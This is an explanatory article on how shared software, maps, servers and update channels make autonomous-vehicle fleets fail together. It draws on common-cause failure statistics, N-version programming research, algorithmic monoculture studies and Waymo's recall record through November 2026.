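# Fleet-wide failure and remote hijacking of autonomous vehicles and robots

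## What do the vehicles or robots in a fleet share?

An autonomous vehicle uses sensors, a computer and software in place of a human driver. Companies that run these vehicles or sell robots install the same software release on all their machines, connect them to the same servers and send fixes over the air. Here, a fleet means all the vehicles or robots that run the same software release or connect to the same operator's servers.

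In May 2026 Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, reported a defect in how its cars respond to flooded roads to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The recall notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covered 3,791 vehicles and put the share with the defect at 100%, since every car had the same automated driving system. By contrast, a carmaker that recalls a badly cast bracket will often estimate that only a few per cent of its cars have the bad part. Regulators mostly focus on how a single driverless car or robot can hurt the people near it, but the recall raises the question of whether one fault or one intruder could affect a whole fleet.

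SAE International, a standards body, grades driving automation by level. At Level 2, commonly called driver assistance, software steers and brakes while a human must supervise. At Level 4, which includes Waymo's robotaxis, no human needs to take over within the system's set conditions. The automated driving system is the hardware and software that do the driving without a human.

### The shared layers

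The most important layer is the driving policy, the software that turns sensor readings into driving decisions and is now largely learned from data. Waymo can identify the cars affected by a defect by software release date alone. In an earlier notice to NHTSA, it recalled 3,067 cars running software released on or after 20 August 2025 but before the 5 November release. As Kurt Knutsson explains for Fox News, backup computers protect against hardware failure, but a working computer can still struggle with an unusual road. A second onboard computer can take over or stop the car if the first one fails, but the car carries on if the policy misjudges the scene while the hardware is working.

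Waymo's cars also share prepared maps of the streets they serve, which the company edits centrally. Waymo first responded to the flooding defect by changing the maps and tightening weather limits. NHTSA says these changes had reached every affected vehicle by 20 April, the day of the incident that prompted them. A car with an outdated map can generally still drive using its sensors, but with less warning of what is round the corner. If it has no usable map of a street, it should stay out or stop.

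Many cars also share sensors and chips, though less uniformly. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras along with lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and radar, and Waymo (2026) describes its short-range lidars as redundant cover for the cameras. The custom chips come from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. Waymo (2026) compares the onboard computer to two independent engines, either of which can carry on if the other develops a fault, and the cars also have backup braking, steering and power. So a car that loses one camera or one computer can keep going, or at least stop under control. These backups would not protect against a design flaw common to every chip of one type, because the spare would have it too. The flooding recall covered both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system, so that defect was not limited to one set of hardware.

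In remote assistance, human staff answer a vehicle's questions from a distance, normally without steering it. Waymo (2024) compares this to phoning a friend, with the car sending a request and continuing to use its own information while it waits. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars, which is plenty if few need help at once.

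How much control remote staff have varies by company. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey that nobody can steer, brake or accelerate its trucks remotely. Tesla wrote to Markey that, as a last resort, its staff can take direct control of a car that is stopped or nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, and said in February that it had never used the tool outside training.

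Advice from remote staff can also cause harm. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation into a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote agent. All seven companies that Markey questioned said their vehicles would ignore dangerous guidance. This case shows that the onboard check can fail, though one case can't show how often.

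Aurora says its trucks would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no remote helper answered. Waymo's cars wait for an answer. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission, which licenses its passenger service, that some cars had stood at dark traffic lights during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025 because its remote agents had fallen behind.

This relies on the idea of a minimal risk condition, the stable state, usually a stop, that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue. How good the stopping place has to be is unsettled. A legal scholar at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society has argued for years that the concept needs a minimum standard. In his view, a car that would simply pause in a live lane while awaiting help, as a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3, where a human must be ready to take over on request.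 If he is right, the stop that every other layer falls back on is sometimes less safe than the term suggests.

The back end is the operator's or maker's servers, which the vehicles depend on for dispatch, maps, remote help, commands and updates. After the blackout, Waymo added a way to mark a whole region as without power, so that cars there have more context and send fewer requests. One entry on a server can therefore change how every car in a district behaves, whether or not the entry is correct. If the servers go down, a Waymo should still be able to steer and brake, because for real-time decisions the system "operates entirely onboard", according to two company executives quoted by SiliconANGLE. But it would not receive new trips, map updates or remote help. It is harder to tell whether other fleets are as independent of their servers. When more than 100 cars of Apollo Go, the robotaxi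 service of the Chinese company Baidu, halted in Wuhan, police blamed a "system malfunction" without elaborating, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*.

All this traffic travels over a mobile network that the operator does not own. A car that loses its signal can stop, or it can keep driving until it needs something from outside. Nuro, another developer, told Markey that its vehicles come to a safe state if they lose all connection. Roger Lanctot, who heads the Mobile Satellite Users Association (MSUA) and so has a commercial interest in satellite links, calls the cellular link a single point of failure for autonomous vehicles of all kinds in MSUA's *Time for Waymo to Add Satellite Connectivity* (2026). His example is 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymos blocked traffic for hours in San Francisco's Presidio district,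 near a large crowd that had come for the fireworks. However, he reports that a panel that included a Waymo manager did not settle what had caused the jam.

Finally, the vehicles in a fleet rely on the same update channel, which delivers new software, and the same signing keys, which are secret numbers the maker uses to prove that the software is its own. A car cut off from updates can keep running its current version, but any bugs in it stay unfixed. A stolen key is worse, because the car would keep working normally but might accept an attacker's software as the maker's.

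### One update from build to rollback

In June 2026, Waymo sent its cars new software after several had driven into closed freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists the dates. Waymo did not describe the mechanics of the update there, so we have to infer them from how over-the-air updates (software sent to vehicles wirelessly) generally work.

Waymo's safety board decided on the recall on 8 June. The new software had to recognise construction zones better, prioritise them over other freeway hazards and slow the car when it might be inside one. For a change like this, engineers rewrite code, retrain the learned parts on new examples, or both. They then assemble everything into one release and test it, usually in simulation first and then on real cars. Waymo told Markey that in every release cycle it checks that the system still rejects unsafe suggestions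 from remote staff.

The maker then signs the release by computing a short code from the software and a secret key. Each vehicle holds the matching public key, which it uses to check that the code fits the software. A valid signature proves where the software came from and that nobody has altered it on the way. It does not prove that the software works properly, so a signed release with a dangerous bug will install like any other.

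Cars typically download the release in the background while the old version keeps running, then install it once parked. Commonly, the car writes the new version to a second storage area and restarts from there, which leaves the old version intact. A careful maker updates a small share of the fleet before the rest. Waymo began updating on 16 June, started returning cars to the freeways on 25 June, and had the new software on every vehicle capable of driverless operation by 29 June, 13 days after it began. The map and weather limits in April took at most one day, so an operator can change a whole fleet's behaviour in at least two ways, and the quicker one doesn't change the driving software.

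Rollback means going back to the old version. If the new one fails to start or fails its own checks, the car can restart from the storage area that still holds the old one. Software that starts normally but drives badly will pass those checks, so someone at the company has to notice the problem and order the rollback. Makers often block a return to very old versions so that an attacker can't reinstall one with a known security hole.

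### Who owns the machines

All of this varies with who owns the fleet. Waymo told NHTSA in both of its 2026 filings that it owned every affected vehicle and so had no owners to notify. It could decide on its own to take its cars off the freeways, and it did so in May. When one company owns the whole fleet, it is responsible for a fault and able to act on it, but it also holds all the controls an intruder would want.

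Private cars with driver assistance depend on their maker for software and on their owners for nearly everything else. Owners can often put off an update, so several versions are on the road at once. Each car also has its own human driver as a safeguard, who according to Waymo must continuously monitor the vehicle and be ready to take control at any time. Drivers can be inattentive, but unlike copies of the same software, they don't all share the same flaws.

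Robots that a maker sells to many owners, for use in warehouses, laboratories and homes, are the loosest kind of fleet. The maker may still write the software and run the servers, but it doesn't necessarily know where a given robot works or who is near it, and it usually can't call the robots back to a depot. Some owners will never install an update, so their robots miss both the bad updates and the good ones.

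Robotaxi fleets are still small. Waymo's recall filings covered 3,791 vehicles in May 2026 and 3,871 in July. Its fleet had grown to roughly 4,000 by October, according to Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. The article also cites a Semafor report, based on unnamed people familiar with the plans, that Waymo intends to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Apollo Go has more than 1,000 vehicles, mostly in China, according to the Los Angeles Times. Tesla has run a driverless service in Austin since June 2025, but its privately owned fleet is far larger, with millions of cars that can run its driver assistance. The largest makers of humanoid robots, such as Unitree and AgiBot in China, ship thousands a year, though shipments are a poor guide to how many robots are switched on and connected.

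### The view that the risk is local

There is a reasonable case for regulating autonomous vehicles and robots one machine at a time, because each machine can do only limited harm. A car can hit only what is in its path, and a robot arm can strike only what is within its reach. Both have limited mass and speed, and a battery that runs down. Malicious software can copy itself across the world in minutes, but a car has to drive to any place where it could do damage.

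The onboard computer makes the driving decisions in response to the street in front of it, and most companies give their staff no way to steer remotely. When a layer fails, the vehicle is designed to stop, which is a nuisance and sometimes a hazard but seldom lethal. A shared defect also does not mean that the whole fleet will crash together. All 3,791 Waymos had the flooding defect, but it mattered only when a car encountered a flooded, higher-speed road, and the hazard listed in the filing is loss of control of a single vehicle.

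On this view, each car's crashes are separate events, the harm a fleet does is their sum, and the right measure is crashes per mile. Waymo does well by that measure. It told Markey that, by its own analysis, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injuries or worse than human drivers in the same areas over its first 127 million driverless miles. If that rate holds, a fleet of 20,000 cars has five times the exposure of a fleet of 4,000 but the same kind of risk, and every mile it takes over from a human driver makes the roads safer.

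## How does sharing one driver change the risk?

Adding up individual crashes is a fair way to measure a fleet's risk if the crashes are independent, meaning that one car's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Failures are correlated if they occur together more often than independent failures would. Cars that share a driver can fail together in three main patterns, which differ in how many cars they involve and how much warning they give.

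### Three patterns of correlated failure

The least dramatic pattern is scattered failure, where a shared defect shows up in different cars at different times. Waymo's flooding defect is an example, since a storm that floods roads in one city doesn't flood them in the others. A crash count measures scattered failures quite well, because the defect just raises every car's crash rate a little. The operator also gets some warning, since the first incident usually happens before most of the cars have run into the problem.

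In same-scene failure, several cars make the same mistake in one place. On 5 November 2026, for example, three Waymos entered a closed stretch of US Route 101 near Burlingame, California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). Human drivers also follow each other into mistakes, but the second driver may notice something the first one missed. Copies of one driving policy will probably make the same decision when they get nearly the same view.

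Fleet-wide failure needs a trigger that reaches every car at once, such as a server fault, a bad update or the loss of the mobile network. The Apollo Go halt in Wuhan may be an example.

A defect that causes scattered failures can later cause many at once. For example, a flaw in how cars handle dark traffic lights might cause occasional failures for years, until a citywide blackout causes many cars to fail on the same evening.

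### The same average with a wider spread

If a fleet has N vehicles and each has a probability p of failing on any given day, the expected number of failures per day is Np. This holds whether or not the vehicles fail together, because expected values add. Sharing a driver changes the variance, which measures how far the daily count tends to be from its average. If the vehicles fail independently, the variance is Np(1 − p). If they all fail together, the count is either 0 or N, and the variance is N²p(1 − p), N times as large.

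With N = 4,000, about the size of Waymo's fleet, and p = 0.001, the fleet averages four failures a day whether the cars fail independently or all together. This p is a round number for illustration, and a failure here could be anything from a needless stop to a crash. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 2. Most days have between two and six failures, and a day with 20 or more would come less than once in 250,000 years. If the cars only ever fail together, all 4,000 fail on one day in 1,000 on average, none fail on the other days, and the standard deviation is about 126.

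Real fleets fall between fully independent failures and cars that always fail together. If every pair of cars has a correlation ρ, where 0 means that they fail independently and 1 means that they always fail together, the variance in the number of failures is Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. For 4,000 cars, a ρ of 0.01 makes the variance about 41 times what it would be under independence. A correlation that small would be hard to notice by watching two cars, but it has a large effect across the fleet because 4,000 cars form about eight million pairs.

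Reliability engineers can handle this with a simple model called the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each unit's failures comes from common causes that hit every unit at once, and that the rest are independent. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat describe it as the de facto model for common-cause failure, because IEC 61508, an international safety standard, includes it. In the example, the whole fleet fails together with probability βp per day. With β = 1%, that is one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years.

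| β | Separate failures per day | Whole fleet fails about once in | Chance of no joint failure in 5 years | Years without one needed to rule out this β (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | never, in practice | 100% | – |
| 1% | 3.96 | 274 years | 98% | 820 |
| 10% | 3.60 | 27 years | 83% | 82 |

Fleet size doesn't affect how often the cars fail together. With β = 1%, a fleet of 20,000 cars would also fail together about once in 274 years, but five times as many cars would fail. So a bigger fleet would have more cars fail on its worst day, even if its crash rate per mile stayed the same.

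The model is crude when applied to a fleet. Engineers use it mainly for a few redundant parts, such as two pumps or three sensors, where they can reasonably assume that a common cause disables all of them. In a fleet, a shared cause might affect only one city, one hardware generation or the cars that have already installed an update. If each common cause affected a tenth of the fleet, a β of 1% would mean 400 cars failing together about once in 27 years.

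### Why a crash record does not reveal β

A fleet with β = 10% has an 83% chance of going five years without a joint failure, while its cars fail individually about 3.6 times a day. Since nobody knows p in advance, an analyst looking at that record would most likely conclude that p was 0.0009 and that the failures were independent. Even an analyst who knew p exactly would need 82 years without a joint failure to rule out a β of 10% with 95% confidence.

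A year of operation gives one year of evidence about fleet-wide failure, however many cars are on the road. Each extra car adds miles, and so adds evidence about p, but cars that depend on the same servers are exposed to the same failures at the same time. New software also makes some of the earlier evidence less relevant, since a clean record with the old release can't show that the new one has no common flaw.

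Engineers therefore tend to estimate β from the design, by judging how well it separates the parts meant to back each other up. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. They extend this argument to systems that run several separately written programs, because no experiment can show that the programs fail independently when failures must be extremely rare.

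### Do separately written programs fail separately?

The obvious remedy for a shared driver is to use several different ones. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority result. If three programs each fail independently once in 1,000 tries, two or more will fail together about three times in a million.

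In 1986 the computer scientists Knight and Leveson published a test of that assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared every answer with that of a trusted reference program.

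Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two cases. The test statistic was 100.51, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these faults, and they found joint failures both between programs from the same university and between programs from different ones.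 They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places even when they work alone.

The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson say that the result may not extend to other programs, and that running several versions could still be worthwhile, though the gain would be smaller than the theory predicts. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. Later work has mostly supported their finding that separately written versions do not fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites a partial replication by Hatton that also found no independence. Hatton later showed, however, that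 using several versions can still make a system more reliable in practice.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) applies a similar test to programs written by language models, covering 12 models, 224 problems and five programming languages. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that programs from different models failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five of them captured less than half of the reliability gain that independence would have brought. Both papers are preprints. If these results carry over to driving, a city with three robotaxi companies would be less exposed to a single fault than a city with one company, but its three fleets would probably still fail in some of the same situations.

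A fleet of copies has even less diversity than this. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of about 0.68 between the forecasting errors of copies of one language model. Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and they were all right or all wrong more often than independent forecasters would be. Forecasting is very different from driving, and the copies all faced the same questions, so the figure is closer to what one might expect when several cars meet the same scene than to the ρ of a whole fleet on an ordinary day.

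### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers who study hiring and lending call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry, borrowed from farming, is that one shock could hit them all at once, as one disease can wipe out a region that grows a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a shock.

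In their model, two firms hire one candidate each from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a common algorithm that ranks them more accurately. If both use the algorithm, the firm that picks second gets the algorithm's second choice. If it had ranked the candidates itself, its favourite would often still be available, and that candidate could be better on average than the algorithm's second choice. Under fairly general conditions, the algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm is better off using it whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people if neither used it. This result depends on the firms competing for the same candidates, so it doesn't transfer directly to cars. The closest equivalent on the road might be a fleet that causes a jam by sending every car down the same shortcut.

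In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied shared training data, which is closer to the problem of fleets. They measured how often every model in a group fails the same person, divided by how often that would happen if the failures were independent. A value of 1 means shared failures are no more common than independence would predict. They trained small groups of models on credit and census data, using either exactly the same examples or different examples from the same source. The models that shared examples generally failed the same people more often, but the error rates were nearly identical, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

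Their results for shared base models were mixed. In a test on photographs of faces, models built on CLIP, a large pretrained image model, had fewer joint failures than models trained from scratch on the photographs alone. The researchers suspect that CLIP's much broader training data kept the models from learning the quirks of the smaller set. So two carmakers that start from the same base model won't necessarily share more failures than two that don't. Carmakers that use different models may still share failures, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that separate language models make many of the same errors, especially when the models are larger or come from the same company.

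*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that several common objections to monoculture fail, and that a quick analogy with agriculture proves little. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in one model of a hiring market. These arguments concern who gets a job or a loan, and have little bearing on many physical failures happening in the same hour.

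A more relevant objection is that any measure of excess agreement depends on the baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that separate models will agree more than chance predicts if some questions are harder than others. Similarly, black ice makes human drivers crash together too, so a fair comparison would count only the joint failures that a mixed group of drivers would have avoided.

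### The case for one good driver

The calculations so far have kept p fixed, which leaves out the best argument for a shared driver, that it makes p much smaller. When a human learns from a near miss, only that person's driving improves, while a software fix like Waymo's in June improves every car in the fleet. The operator can also fix a scattered defect before most of the cars encounter it.

Waymo publishes and updates a comparison of its cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel, more than twice the mileage used for the figures it gave Senator Markey.

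| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo estimates that this amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The 95% reduction is based on only about three serious crashes, compared with 58 expected. Even if the true rate were three times as high, the reduction would still be about 85%.

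The human figures come from police reports and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates, weighted towards the areas where its cars drive most. Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported, but does not adjust the other two rows. The method has passed peer review, and anyone can download the data. The human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, which weakens the comparison. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that partly addresses this by comparing its cars with recent models. The study, which is still under review, found that Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims.

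Outside checks broadly agree, though with smaller numbers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, but a higher rate than humans in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). That measure includes minor crashes, so it can't be compared directly with Waymo's injury figures. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it added cars. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

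### Why a good average does not limit the worst day

Waymo's figures are good evidence that its cars are much safer than human drivers on ordinary days in the places where they drive. They are much weaker evidence about joint failure, partly because Waymo, to match police data, includes only crashes in which something touched its car. A street full of stalled Waymos does not count unless something hits one of them. The three cars on Route 101 would not count, because they hit nothing and the comparison excludes freeways. The figures also pool all software releases, so a dangerous new release could take some time to show up in an average over 271 million miles. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to compare deaths separately.

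The error margins have a similar limit. Waymo calculates them with the Poisson distribution, which is standard for counting independent events, so they measure how far luck could have shifted the average if each crash was independent. They don't measure how likely 4,000 cars are to fail in the same hour, because the calculation assumes that such clusters don't occur.

How much this matters depends on whether harm grows faster than the number of cars that fail. In the worked example with β = 1%, fleet-wide failures account for only 1% of all car failures in the long run. If 4,000 failures on one day did no more harm than 4,000 spread over 1,000 days, an 82% cut in injury crashes would easily outweigh them, and crashes per mile would be the right measure. But some harm does grow faster. One stalled car needs a tow truck, while thousands could block ambulances across a city and leave each of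 Waymo's 70 or so remote agents with more than 50 cars to sort out. A common cause could also be more dangerous than the typical failure counted in p, for instance if it affected the brakes.

The beta-factor model also covers only accidental failures. An intruder who gained control of a fleet would choose when it failed, so past failure rates could not show how likely such a failure was.

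## What do software recalls show about defects shared by a whole fleet?

Recalls are the best public record of accidental faults in a fleet, because a company that finds a safety defect has to describe it to a regulator. Under US law, a manufacturer that decides its product has such a defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and fix it for free. In a software recall the fix is new software, so nobody has to take a car to a garage. Waymo reported the freeway defect on 12 June 2026, four days after its safety board decided on the recall (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo calls its recalls voluntary, meaning that NHTSA did not order them, but it must still report any defect it knows about.

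A recall usually doesn't take the affected cars off the road. In five of its eight recalls so far, Waymo had updated every affected car before it filed the notice.

Waymo's recalls tend to cover the whole fleet because nearly all its cars run the same release. All six filings from February 2024 to June 2026 gave the same 100% share as the flooding notice. A recall covers fewer cars when the defect affects something only some of them can do. The June 2026 recall, for instance, left out cars that could not drive on freeways without a human.

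### Waymo's eight recalls

The last column of the table counts the days from the first listed event until every car had the fix.

| Filed | Defect | Vehicles | First listed event | Fix on every car | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Misjudged the path of a towed pickup | 444 | 11 December 2023 | 12 January 2024 | 32 |
| June 2024 | Could hit poles standing in the roadway | 672 | 21 May 2024 | 6 June 2024 | 16 |
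| May 2025 | Hit gates and chains | 1,212 | 4 December 2022 | 26 December 2024 | 753 |
| December 2025 | Passed stopped school buses | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 56 |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for floodwater | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | Interim limits only at filing | – |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 79 |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | October 2026 | None at filing | – |
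| November 2026 | Moved off after an officer's signal to stop | 4,488 | 8 May 2026 | 6 November 2026 | 182 |

Press reports differ on the size of the two November recalls. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), which gives the recall numbers and details from the filings, and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) both put it at 4,488 vehicles. An earlier report gave 3,871, according to The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents. The June recall covered exactly 3,871 vehicles, so the figure was probably carried over from it. If 4,488 is right, a defect in one release now affects about ten times as many cars as in February 2024.

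### The first three recalls

On 11 December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards at an angle, so that part of it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo approaching from behind wrongly predicted how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), both collisions happened at low relative speed and neither caused an injury. Waymo considered the arrangement exceptionally rare, but several cars from one fleet can encounter the same rare obstacle if it stays on the road, as two did here. Waymo (2024) says it told Phoenix police about the collisions the same day and began installing a fix on 20 December.

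The next recall followed a single crash. On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide:

- The pole stood within the roadway, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the surface where cars can drive.
- The software gave the pole a low damage score.
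- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

The defect therefore involved two of the layers the fleet shares, the driving software and the map. Waymo corrected both on all 672 cars in 16 days.

Waymo took far longer to fix the software that let its cars hit gates and chains. NHTSA opened an inquiry in May 2024 and asked Waymo about seven collisions since December 2022. Waymo says it had already identified the problem and was working on it. It later told NHTSA about nine more collisions, the last on 11 December 2024, while it was still rolling out the improved software. None of the 16 collisions caused an injury. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo claims only that the new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions. It filed the recall in May 2025, more than four months after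 the last car got the update.

### School buses and the doubtful remedy

Waymo's software has a feature that keeps its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that had stopped for a school bus could then wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out. The fault arose because an old feature interacted badly with new predictions, so testing either alone might well have missed it.

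Most of the fleet had the release by mid-September, and the first known event came on 22 September. Waymo's engineers saw such events become more frequent and traced the cause in October. The company then sent out a hotfix, a repair outside the normal release schedule, which reached all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 such incidents. In one, a Waymo drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. NHTSA had opened its inquiry in October because of a media report about one car. Since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency reasoned that there had probably been other cases. A single incident is also evidence about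 every car in the fleet because they all run the same driving software.

The August release may not have caused every case. Atlanta's public schools reported six cases "since May", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Any that happened before the release must have had another cause.

There were also early doubts about the remedy. Austin officials counted at least five violations after Waymo told them of a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. On 24 November, a week after the last car received the hotfix, NHTSA was still asking Waymo by email whether it had a fix in place (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

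NHTSA opened a formal query into the remedy on 6 November 2026. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and the agency says most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the fix (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026 (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

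The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and about 50 weeks passed between then and the query. If the fix had cut the weekly rate by 80%, there would still have been slightly more incidents after it than before, ignoring school holidays and changes in the number of cars. However, a lack of citations is weaker evidence than a lack of incidents, since somebody has to see a car pass a bus and report it. Even if the fix did reduce the rate that much, cars with the new software were still passing stopped school buses.

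### Floods and freeways

The flooding recall also began with one event. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo imposed map and weather limits that day as an interim measure, and was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. So the limits did not solve the whole problem, though the recall concerns only higher-speed roads and these cars may have been on slower ones.

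Waymo's cars have had even more trouble with construction zones. On 11 April 2026, one in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into planned freeway works, and five similar events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help its cars recognise closures. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a lane and into active construction. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up in a construction zone and police chased it. The car left the freeway and stopped in a residential neighbourhood.

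Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it had found and dealt with the root causes. The June update was meant to fix those causes, and it also changed how cars respond to emergency vehicles in construction zones. Waymo told NHTSA that it had also improved how its cars handle planned closures and enabled remote staff to do more for a car that had entered one. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates the return to freeways, starting in Phoenix, to 29 July. Waymo's filing gives a date about a month earlier, perhaps because the earlier trips carried no paying passengers.

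By October, the cars were entering closed lanes again. AutoSpies reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. On 5 November, three cars entered the closure on Route 101. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and officers had to block it with their cruisers, according to Freedom Bunker. Three more closed-lane incidents occurred on 9 November.

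On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo from operating or testing them on the state's freeways. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest incidents had come after Waymo's corrective actions. The ban will stay until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. When the order became public on 17 November, Waymo said it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. Potter lists five freeway markets including California, among them Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo had restricted its cars within a day in May, but in November some were still entering closed lanes four days after the Route 101 incident.

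Waymo has not explained publicly why the June update fell short. Each repair may have dealt only with the most recent version of the problem. The Phoenix cars had missed ramp signs and the Bay Area cars had driven between cones, and roadworks can vary in many other ways. A repair for a rare event is also hard to check. AutoSpies mentions no incidents before October, so someone reviewing the update at the end of September might have concluded that it had worked. The 13 incidents in April and May and the 11 in October and November don't show whether the rate changed, because Waymo has not said how many freeway miles its cars drove in each period, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the company expanded its California service area in August.

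Waymo filed a new recall for closed freeway lanes on 19 November. It has no remedy ready and is keeping its driverless cars off freeways. The same day, it filed another recall for a defect it had already fixed. On 8 May, a Waymo stopped at an intersection when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to. Cross-traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo finished installing the fix on 6 November, six months after the crash.

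### Cruise and Tesla

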